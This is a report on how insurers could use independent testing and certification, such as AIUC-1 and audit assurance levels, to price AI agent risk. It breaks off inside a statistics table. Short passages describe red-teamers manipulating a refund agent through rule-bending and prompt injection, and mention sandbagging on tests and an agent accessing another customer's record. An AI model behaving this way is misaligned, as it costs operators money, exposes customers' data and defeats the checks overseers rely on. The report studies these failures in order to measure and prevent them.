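# Independent Verification of AI Systems as a Basis for Insurance: Methods, Limits and Evidence on Losses

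## How do insurers price a risk, and why would they want an AI system checked?

Independent verification of an AI system is an examination by someone other than its developer or operator that produces a finding others can rely on. Insurers have become interested in these findings because businesses now let AI systems answer customers, move money and change software, and want somebody to share the cost when that goes wrong. Insurers have to set a price in advance. They can calculate it from past claims for most risks but usually can't for AI, and testing the system itself is one possible alternative.

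### Expected loss

Any premium starts from the expected loss, the amount the insurer should pay out on average:

expected loss = frequency × severity × exposure

Frequency is how often losses occur per unit of use, severity is how much each loss costs, and exposure is how many units of use the insurer covers. In an invented example, an insurer covers 10,000 cars for a year, 5% of them have an accident, and the average accident costs $4,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $4,000 × 10,000, or $2 million, which is $200 per car.

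The insurer charges more than that because it has to pay staff and brokers, hold capital in reserve and make a profit. If it charges $300, it collects $3 million and pays out $2 million, so its loss ratio (claims cost divided by premiums earned) is 67%. If the real accident rate turns out to be eight in a hundred, claims come to $3.2 million, the loss ratio is 107%, and the insurer loses money even before paying its staff and brokers.

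The same sum works for a shop's refund chatbot. Suppose it handles a million conversations a year, one in 50,000 ends in a costly mistake, and the average mistake costs $2,000. The expected loss is $40,000. At one mistake in 10,000 conversations it would be $200,000, and nothing in the shop's accounts would tell an insurer which of the two chatbots it was looking at. Exposure is also an awkward quantity here. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that premiums should follow how much a company uses its AI, and not only its revenue or headcount, because usage shifts so fast. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and many of the co-authors come from insurers and brokers. They know the trade, and they also have an interest in its growth.)

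### The trouble with past claims

A car insurer can estimate risk by counting past accidents, without a theory of why people crash. With 10,000 cars it expects 500 accidents a year, and if accidents are independent of one another, chance alone will usually move that total by only 4 or 5%. With 100 cars it expects five, and chance will routinely move the total by nearly half. So the method works only if the insurer has many comparable cases and next year resembles last year.

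AI supplies neither. On an October 2026 earnings call, the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Part of the shortage may come from how insurers classify losses. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance advisers, told Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, that many insurers quietly treat AI incidents as extensions of cyber, fraud or professional liability risk. An insurer that files a loss under "cyber" learns nothing about AI from it. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London market, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and acknowledged that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", because insurers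 collected little information about their customers' AI use.

AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, and 137% in 2025 alone, according to a study by the broker Gallagher. Insurers can take this as a warning, but they can't get a claim frequency from it, because nobody has divided the number of suits by the amount of AI in use, and many of the suits concern patents and copyright rather than mistakes a system made at work.

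The severity of AI losses is no easier to estimate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four losses: CAD 812 for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all four to systems confidently generating false content, but two of them don't fit that description. Criminals deceived Arup with a tool that worked as they intended, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books used for training. That leaves two data points, which differ by five orders of magnitude, and the larger is the amount claimed from Google, which no court has yet awarded.

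Claims records for AI also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human oversight) can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, which means it grows eightfold over an ordinary twelve-month policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also built two indices from public data, one of AI incidents and one of AI usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer still using its 2023 frequency in 2025 would have overestimated it about fivefold. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events. They also think the worst single losses are getting bigger, as the incidents in the news have gone from invented refund policies to wrongful-death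 suits. If both trends are real, old claims overstate frequency and understate severity, so an insurer relying on them can't tell whether its price is too high or too low.

They propose measuring the system as it is now. A performance evaluation, which tests how often a system fails under the conditions expected in use, could provide "quasi-actuarial" data in place of the missing claims history. Such a test helps mainly with estimating frequency, and much less with severity. Many failures also cause no loss, so insurers would still need to convert the failure rate into a loss rate.

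### What the buyer knows and the insurer doesn't

Even an insurer that knew the industry's average losses exactly would be exposed, because buyers usually know more than the insurer about the risk they want to insure. Economists including George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the consequences in the 1970s.

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. Imagine a hundred companies that each run an AI customer-service agent. Fifty have built careful safeguards and can each expect to lose $10,000 a year. The other fifty haven't, and can each expect to lose $30,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone the average, $20,000. Most of the careful companies decide this is a bad deal and don't buy. The insurer now collects $1 million from the careless fifty and pays them $1.5 million.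 It can raise the price to $30,000, but then it gives up on the careful companies, which it would rather insure.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Over 90% saw a need for AI cover, and interest was higher among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already had a serious failure. The report interprets this as a hint of adverse selection. That caution seems right, because heavy users have more exposure, but an insurer can ask about their use and charge for it. Adverse selection comes only from the part of the risk that the insurer can't see.

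The theory of adverse selection also assumes that buyers know whether they are high or low risk. Many businesses that use AI may not know this. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five said it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If neither the buyer nor the insurer knows how often a system fails, the problem is shared ignorance rather than adverse selection, and a test would inform both.

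A check before the sale can address this problem by showing the insurer which companies belong to the careful fifty, so that it can offer them a price near $10,000 and win them back. Jia and colleagues found that some insurers already examine a customer's AI systems and governance before granting cover, and compared this to a technical audit. They also applied the standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable and found three serious obstacles for generative AI: very large possible losses, large average losses, and this gap in information. A check can narrow the information gap but does little to reduce the largest possible loss.

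Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose one of the careful companies has an employee approve every refund above $500. The company passes the check, buys the policy, and three months later moves the employee to other work, since the insurer will now pay for the mistakes. The check was honest and accurate when it was done, but the insurer now covers a system without that approval step.

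A check before the sale can't catch that, so insurers set conditions that last for the life of the policy. The contract might require the company to keep the approval step, report any change of AI model, or allow retesting every quarter. It might also require the company to pay the first part of every loss, so that it still has some incentive to prevent losses. These conditions matter more for AI than for a warehouse because a policyholder can unintentionally change its risk a great deal between signing and renewal by installing an update.

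### Who is involved

In the Air Canada case, the airline had to honour a false refund policy given by its chatbot. The airline was the operator, the business that uses an AI system (called the "deployer" in much of the literature). A developer builds the system. Often one developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the underlying model and another turns it into a product for a particular job.

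That is the usual pattern, and contracts reinforce it. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. The operator bears any loss above that cap. Operators are therefore the natural buyers of insurance, both for damage to their own business and for claims others bring against them, though developers buy it too.

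The insurer carries the risk and pays the claims. In specialised lines of insurance, a managing general agent often does the underwriting on the insurer's behalf, deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. The verifier, which can be an outside testing firm or the insurer's own engineers, examines the system and reports its findings. It normally pays nothing if a finding proves wrong.

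Reinsurers, which insure insurers, worry particularly about accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. The car calculation above assumed that accidents are independent. But three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could reach thousands of policyholders in the same week. Testing each policyholder's AI system separately won't show how many would fail together.

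### The market in late 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is unintended. Businesses bought general liability, professional liability and cyber policies that don't mention AI, and a policy that doesn't exclude a cause of loss will often cover it. This is called silent cover, whereas affirmative cover names AI losses and specifies what the insurer will pay for. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under silent cover as of March 2026. The figure has to be rough, because they also stress that insurers can't see this exposure, but nobody in the trade seems to dispute that most of it is silent. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance start-up Testudo, told Ross (2026) that traditional underwriters are "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

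Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes their scope. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", an insurance category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which is worded to reach any "actual or alleged use" of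 AI.

The scope of the standard forms is unclear. They define generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates the danger of AI losses with a miscalibrated camera system that passes an entire defective production run. A court may one day have to decide whether a camera that marks a part as sound has created a "response".

Regulators have refused few of the exclusions, though counts of how many they have approved differ. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the American independent insurance agents' association, gives a count by Insuraviews, a firm that tracks regulatory filings, of just over 41% approved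 and under 1% refused by 21 April. Most likely, more than half of the filings in the second count were still waiting for a decision, which would explain the difference. Among those decided, approvals outnumbered refusals by over forty to one. Regulators who refused filings cited overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state laws.

An insurer that gets an exclusion approved may not use it. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool", and the insurer AIG won the option to use one but said it had no current plans to do so. In July 2026, one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. That will become clear as individual policies are renewed.

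Affirmative cover is growing from a small base. The London insurers Beazley and CFC both offer it, and CFC extended its version to intellectual property policies in September, as McGee reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (2026). From January 2027, the American firm Cowbell will sell a standalone policy that can be triggered by an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

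Some of these products involve no test. Testudo says it can quote a price within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business and model provider. But the reinsurer Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. There are signs that more insurers will want evidence. Insuraviews expects some to write exclusions that restore cover for "disclosed and auditable AI use". The chief executive of Chubb, one of the largest American insurers, told analysts in October that he could imagine certification standards helping underwriters (Hemenway, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*, 2026).

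### Two claims about verification

People who recommend verification to insurers usually expect two things from it, and often in the same sentence.

Verification could help an insurer in two ways. It could predict losses, if AI systems that do well in a check go on to have fewer or less expensive losses than systems that do badly. It could also prevent losses, if checking a system leads it to have fewer than it otherwise would. Car insurance has examples of both. A driver's record of past crashes helps predict future crashes but doesn't prevent them, while an inspection that leads to worn brakes being replaced can prevent a crash.

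Predicting losses can help prevent them. Trout and colleagues hope that lower premiums for safer systems will push operators to make improvements, and CSIS describes a similar process. This works only if the discount is worth more to the operator than the repair costs, and if the repair works outside the test as well as in it. A check can distinguish good systems from bad ones even if these conditions aren't met.

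An insurer that can tell which companies cost $10,000 to insure and which cost $30,000 can charge each group what it costs, or refuse to cover the expensive one. The insurer can make money this way even if the check doesn't change any company's AI system. In that case, the total harm stays the same and only who pays for it changes.

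## What does an independent check of an AI system involve?

A hypothetical shop uses an AI agent that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to $500 on its own. An employee approves anything larger. Agents like this are ordinary products. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells them, says they may open customer data, trigger workflows and escalate cases as well as answer questions. An insurer is considering covering the agent's mistakes and asks a verifier to check it first. Several of the decisions that shape the result come before testing.

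### Choosing the system and defining failure

The shop's agent consists of a model from an outside developer, written instructions from the shop, a refund policy it consults, a connection to the payment system, and filters on what it may write. The verifier records the version of every part so that later changes can be detected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, warns of "configuration drift". This happens when the model stays the same but somebody adds a tool or loosens a filter, so the audit no longer describes the system in use.

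The verifier also records what the agent is for. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) calls this the "operating envelope" in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The envelope covers the tasks, users, tools, limits and approval rules within which a system may operate. If the shop's envelope covers refunds for online customers who write in English, a good result is no evidence of how the agent handles customers who write in Spanish.

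A company can also choose to submit the system that makes it look best. Suppose the shop also runs a telephone agent with a higher refund limit, but submits only the chat agent for checking. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness", in which a finding that is true of the system the auditor examined is misleading about the company. An insurer can protect itself fairly easily by making sure that the policy covers the same agent the verifier examined.

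The parties then have to agree on what counts as a failure, which can change the failure rate a great deal. Say the verifier runs 1,000 test conversations, 100 of which involve a refund request. In 12 of the 1,000, the agent states a refund rule that the shop doesn't have. In three of those 12, it also pays money that the shop doesn't owe. The failure rate is 1.2% if an invented rule counts as a failure, 0.3% if only a wrongful payment does, and 3% if the verifier counts wrongful payments per refund request. An insurer comparing two agents needs to know that both verifiers calculated the rate the same way. For pricing, wrongful payments are closest to a claim, though Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money just by stating a wrong rule.

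### How much the verifier may see

A verifier's access limits what it can conclude. The kinds of access can be ranked roughly from least to most revealing, although a verifier may well be able to test a system without seeing any company records.

| Access | What the verifier gets | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The company's written answers | What the company claims about itself |
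| Records and interviews | Policies, logs, past decisions, conversations with staff | Whether practice matches policy in the cases it sampled |
| Black-box | The ability to send requests and read the responses | How the system behaves on the requests it tried |
| Grey-box | Some of the system's workings, such as internal logs or a version with the safeguards off | How much the good behaviour depends on the safeguards, and whether the company's own test results hold up |
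| White-box | The model's internal numbers (its weights and activations), often with permission to retrain it | Whether the model can do things that ordinary requests don't bring out |

The shop can't offer white-box access to a model it rents, because most leading developers keep their weights secret. It can still give access to everything it built itself: the instructions, policy documents, payment permissions and logs. These cover most of what matters to an insurer of refund mistakes, because an out-of-date policy document or an over-generous payment permission will cause losses however good the model is.

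Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold material from an auditor, such as customers' privacy. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments for sensitive material, which should also keep the company from watching the tests and preparing its system for them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

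### The tests

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every system, so the shop can use it to compare models. It costs little, and the shop can usually look up its model's scores without running anything. But the tasks weren't written to test this shop's refund policy, and developers may have trained on questions that have been public for a while. Trout and colleagues also report that scores on accuracy and honesty benchmarks have kept improving from one generation of models to the next, while predictability and consistency, which matters a lot to insurers, have improved more slowly than capability.

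A performance evaluation estimates how often the agent fails when it is used as the shop expects. The verifier takes a sample of real customer conversations, removes personal details and turns them into scripts for simulated customers. If 60% of real customers ask about deliveries, about 60% of the scripts should cover them. The simulated customers talk to a copy of the agent connected to a dummy payment system, and graders check the transcripts and payments against the agreed definition of failure. The resulting failure rate varies by chance from one sample to another.

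Red teaming instead tests how badly the agent can fail when somebody is trying to make it fail. Testers pose as dishonest customers. They might try to talk the agent out of its rules, or hide instructions in material it reads (prompt injection). If they succeed in 20 of 200 attempts, the insurer can't treat that 10% as the failure rate to expect in real use, because nobody knows what share of real customers will try the same thing, or how skilled they'll be. The insurer does learn how severe a failure could be. For example, a manipulative customer may be able to get past the $500 limit if it exists only in the agent's written instructions, but can't take more than $500 at a time if the payment system itself enforces the limit.

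In deliberate fault injection, also called chaos testing, testers cause a failure in a system the agent relies on, without changing the agent itself. For example, they might make the payment system issue a refund without sending the confirmation, then see whether the agent pays again. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers conduct or require this "where applicable", along with performance evaluations and red teaming. It seems particularly useful for customer-service agents, whose most expensive mistakes are made through other people's systems. It can also show how each policyholder's agent would react if a shared model provider went down, but not how likely such an outage is.

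### Why a lending model is easier to check

All this is harder for an agent than for a model that makes one prediction at a time. Suppose a lender has a model that predicts whether applicants will repay, and records of 10,000 loans it granted five years ago. The verifier hides the outcomes, runs the old applications through the model, and counts the defaults among the loans the model would have approved. If it would have approved 8,000 loans and 160 of those defaulted, the default rate is 2%. Nobody has to interpret anything, and a second verifier with the same records and model should get the same number.

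A known limitation of this method is that the records cover only people who received loans, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved. Old loans may also be a poor guide to repayment in a different economy. Still, the verifier can compare the system's predictions with recorded outcomes, which helps to explain why the reinsurer Munich Re could evaluate and insure a mortgage-screening tool.

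There is no answer key for testing the shop's agent. When a customer writes about a kettle that broke 70 days after purchase, a polite refusal, an offer of repair and a handover to staff might all be acceptable. The verifier therefore has to write criteria for people or another AI model to apply. Graders make mistakes, so a sensible verifier checks an AI grader against human ones. The same opening message may lead to different conversations on different days, so each scenario needs several runs. The verifier can't just replay an old conversation, because the customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written.

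An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. It might pay the correct refund after opening another customer's record to find the order. A grader who looks only at the refund would mark this a success. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that monitoring should cover the sequence of an agent's actions and their consequences as well as the final output. That can be a lot to review. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, writes that an agent typically goes through hundreds of cycles of deciding and acting before a person sees the output.

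### Controls and records

Even a very good test result describes the agent only on the days of the test. An audit of the organisation's practices is meant to find out whether the organisation is likely to keep the agent working as well as it did then. Auditors look at who can change the agent, who notices when it goes wrong, and what happens next.

If a company requires an employee to approve refunds above $500, an auditor can read the policy to confirm that the rule exists, then look for the approvals on 40 large refunds from the last quarter to see whether anyone follows it. If every approval came two seconds after the request, the employee was probably clicking a button without reading. AIUC likewise asks for evidence that a control was well designed and that it operated effectively.

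Many models produce a written account of their reasoning, but AIUC advises against relying on it to explain why the agent paid a refund, since it may not match the steps the model actually took. AIUC prefers a log of inputs and outputs, which tools the agent used, which permissions it had, and who approved or overrode what. A verifier can compare this log with the payment system's own records.

### Report, repair and retest

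A useful report describes the system, the conditions it is meant to operate in, the tests, the findings, the limitations and the changes that would require another check. Counts are more useful to an insurer than a verdict. An insurer can use "three wrongful payments in 100 refund requests" to set a price, but it can use "passed" only if it knows what passing required. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

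The shop then repairs the faults the verifier found, and through these repairs the check itself might prevent losses. The repairs also complicate the measurement, because the shop can fix the exact conversations that failed and leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, if the agent invented a 90-day refund rule for kettles, the shop can add an instruction that covers only kettles, and the agent might still invent rules for other products. A careful retest therefore repeats the failed conversations and adds new ones about other products, such as toasters.

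How soon the shop needs another check depends on what changes. AIUC's list of material changes includes a new model version, new instructions or data sources, new tools, different approval thresholds and different human oversight. Under that list, the shop would need a reassessment if it moved the employee who approves large refunds to another job. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected part if the company can show that the rest is unchanged. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of checks to the rate of change. They propose reviewing a company's governance perhaps yearly, reviewing technical decisions after each major release or incident, and using continuous automated monitoring for behaviour that can shift from day to day.

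### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two verifiers can both report "no serious problems found" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a finding deserves. The levels don't rate the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude, at a high level of assurance, that a company's safeguards are terrible. The AALs are intended for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best, not for businesses such as shops.

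**AAL-1, limited assurance**, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send requests to several versions of one system, can switch some of its filters on and off, and see limited internal information. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. For the rest, they mostly rely on what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditors could easily miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out.

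**AAL-2, moderate assurance**, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also check for sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. This level can expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but it can miss problems in parts the auditors didn't sample or a long-running effort to hide something.

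**AAL-3, high assurance**, is a multi-year audit in which the auditors may examine any system, process or decision. They have white-box access, and they track the company's use of computing power so that they would detect a large secret training run. Someone other than the company has to pay them. A certificate at this level would lapse automatically when something important changed. Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment, remains a concern, and Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

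At **AAL-4, very high assurance**, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of resources. The methods resemble those used in arms control: several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, hardware checks, and rewards for whistleblowers. Cheating should go undetected only if it relies on evasion techniques that the designers never thought of or on unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

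In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

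At these prices, such an audit is too expensive for a single shop. A refund chatbot with an expected loss of $40,000 a year would take more than seven years to lose as much as the cheapest AAL-1 audit costs. An audit makes more financial sense for a developer whose model is used by thousands of shops, since all their insurers could use it. But it would not cover an individual shop's refund policy or payment permissions. AIUC likewise says that a model provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has set up its own system properly. Ideally, an insurer of AI agents would have a deep audit of each major model and a cheap check of each deployment.

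### Invented answers in four standards

Verifiers often work from a published standard, and a certificate shows the insurer that the system or organisation met it. But the standards differ in what they require. The easiest way to see this is to take one failure, such as Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund rule, and check whether each of the well-known standards would have required a company to test for it.

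ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to decide how it will verify its AI systems and by what criteria, but lets it choose which failures to check for. An airline could therefore hold the certificate without ever having measured how often its chatbot makes up information. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes that ISO 42001 targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour.

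The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary guidance, and nobody can get certified against it directly. The original text refers broadly to "valid and reliable" systems, but a 2024 supplement on generative AI names invented answers, which it calls "confabulation", and suggests ways to look for them.

STAR for AI is an assurance programme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and builds on the Alliance's catalogue of AI controls. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to verify that a company has assessed AI-specific risks. The risks listed are bias, robustness, data provenance and adversarial threats, so invented answers would have to be assessed under robustness. The auditor also checks whether technical audits such as red teaming are formalised, which shows whether a testing procedure exists more than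 what its results were.

AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025 specifically for AI agents, is the most direct of the four. It has separate requirements for safeguards against "hallucinated outputs", outside testing at least every three months, and a plan in case an invented answer costs customers a lot of money. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' copy of the testing requirement, marks it as mandatory and lists a report of the results as the expected evidence.

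| Standard | Names invented answers | Requires a test for them | Sets a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No | No, the organisation chooses its tests | No |
| NIST framework | Yes, in the 2024 supplement | No, it is voluntary | No |
| STAR for AI | Not in the auditors' list of AI-specific risks | No specific test in that list | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes, at least every three months | No figure in the published requirements |

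The last column is empty because a single acceptable failure rate for all agents would make little sense. An invented answer about a drug dose can kill somebody, while one about a film's running time is only a nuisance. An insurer therefore can't learn an agent's failure rate from any of these certificates. An agent that invents answers in 0.1% of conversations and one that does so in 2% might both hold AIUC-1, if AIUC was satisfied with the rest of the evidence. The insurer needs the test report to tell them apart.

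### How AIUC-1 works

The release of 15 July 2026 lists 53 requirements, two of which AIUC has retired and merged into others. The remaining 51 fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of them concern policies, safeguards and records. Six call for tests by a third party at least once a quarter, and these cover:

- resistance to deliberate attack
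- harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice
- answers outside the agent's intended subject
- further high-risk outputs that the company has identified for its own agent
- invented answers
- the agent's use of tools, including unauthorised actions

None of the six is specifically about outages or other faults in the surrounding systems, so fault injection isn't a standard part of the programme.

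Each requirement comes with controls that a company "should" have and, usually, others that it "may" have. To stop the agent misusing its payment tool, the shop should restrict the tool to approved functions, cap its transactions and log every use. An outside tester then tries to make the agent pay refunds it isn't allowed to pay. Human approval for sensitive operations is only a "may" control, so the shop could stop having an employee approve large refunds and still meet the requirement, provided that the other controls were in place. An insurer that wants an employee to approve large refunds has to write that into the policy.

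The requirement on accountability for changes is that a company should define which changes need formal approval. Examples include switching models, rewriting the agent's main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and any change that moves test performance by 10% in either direction. This lets a verifier trace how the agent in use came to differ from the one in the report.

The two society requirements, which cover cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass harm, are the least independently checked because their main evidence is the model developer's own test results. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at how the auditor tested both the safety and the society requirements, since documents alone can satisfy some of them. This warning applies more to the society requirements, because the safety requirements include three of the quarterly outside tests.

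In an AIUC certification, an audit firm accredited by AIUC examines the applicant's controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this work as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies and processes. AIUC carries out the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. It also wrote the standard and sells insurance to certified companies, so it has an interest at nearly every stage.

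Sigman, who works for the accredited auditor Schellman, says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit, usually starting with the riskiest. AIUC looks for gaps in the evidence and safeguards and helps close them. It then runs its technical tests on the agent in production, and the full audit comes last. *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, from another auditor, Sensiba, describes a similar sequence, in which the auditor helps find gaps and the company fixes any weaknesses the tests expose before the final audit.

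The certificate describes the agent after repairs, so a shop that needed two months of help gets the same document as a shop that needed none. An insurer might reasonably expect the second shop to look after its agent better over the following year, but it can tell the two apart only by asking for the original findings.

Zeltser raises two more difficulties. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant decides what counts as one and which tools and data the check will cover. The applicant also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas an outside body accredits those for ISO 42001.

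Even so, the programme is growing. When Sensiba received provisional accreditation, it named Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow auditors. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. AIUC had already partnered in October with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call their joint offering the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This should make AIUC-1 familiar to many more companies, but it doesn't add the pass mark that AIUC-1 lacks.

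After certification, AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and the full assessment every year. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the most recent quarterly results. An insurer renewing a policy ten months after the audit has even more reason to ask, since the policyholder may have changed its model twice by then.

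## How many tests does it take to know how often a system fails?

The voice-agent company ElevenLabs insured its agents after a certification process that includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Simulated attacks can't give a failure rate for ordinary use. But even if a verifier ran 5,000 ordinary conversations with the shop's refund agent and found no failures, the agent could still be failing 600 times in every million conversations. The rate could be higher still if the tests were related or the grading was imperfect.

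### Clean results and the rule of three

If the agent's true failure rate is p, a single conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tests are also independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely, n conversations in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 conversations in a row would go well about 37% of the time, and 5,000 in a row practically never.

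To get an upper bound, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate p is about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, and it relies on ln(1 − p) being almost exactly −p when p is small. For 5,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, which is 600 failures in a million uses. An insurer that wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6.

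The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. Of the two refund chatbots described earlier, the better one made a costly mistake in one conversation in 50,000 and the worse one in one in 10,000. The better one would get through 5,000 tests without a costly mistake about 90% of the time, and the worse one about 61% of the time, so an insurer can learn little from a clean result about which one it is looking at. A verifier needs 30,000 clean tests to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and 150,000 to show that it is below one in 50,000.

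### When some tests fail

Suppose the verifier finds five failures in 5,000 conversations. The estimated failure rate is 0.1%, but another 5,000 conversations might easily produce two failures or nine. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%, so the highest plausible rate is about seven times the lowest. If the true rate were at the lower end, five or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, five or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

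The precision of a measured failure rate depends mostly on how many failures the tests find. As a rough guide, k failures give a margin of error of 2/√k times the rate in either direction. With 100 failures the margin is about 20% of the rate, which would be good enough for most insurers. Systems that fail less often need more tests to produce 100 failures, and an agent that fails in 0.1% of conversations needs about 100,000.

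Once the faults behind all five failures are fixed, estimating the repaired agent's failure rate requires a new sample of tests. The verifier ran the original 5,000 on the old agent, so they don't count as 5,000 passes for the repaired one.

### Fifty versions of the same question

Verifiers often write a limited number of scenarios and generate variants of each. Suppose the 5,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 50 variants each. One scenario concerns the kettle that broke after 70 days, and its variants change the customer's name, tone and wording. All 50 depend on the same paragraph of the refund policy. If the agent misreads that paragraph, it may fail most of them, and if it reads the paragraph correctly, passing all 50 provides little more evidence than passing one.

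Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent tests that a group of related ones is worth:

effective tests = total tests / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants per scenario and r is the correlation between variants of the same scenario. A variant is as informative as a new scenario when r is 0, and all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together when r is 1. With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 tests are equivalent to about 196 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.5% instead of 0.06%.

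| How the verifier spends 5,000 tests (r = 0.5) | Worth in independent tests | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
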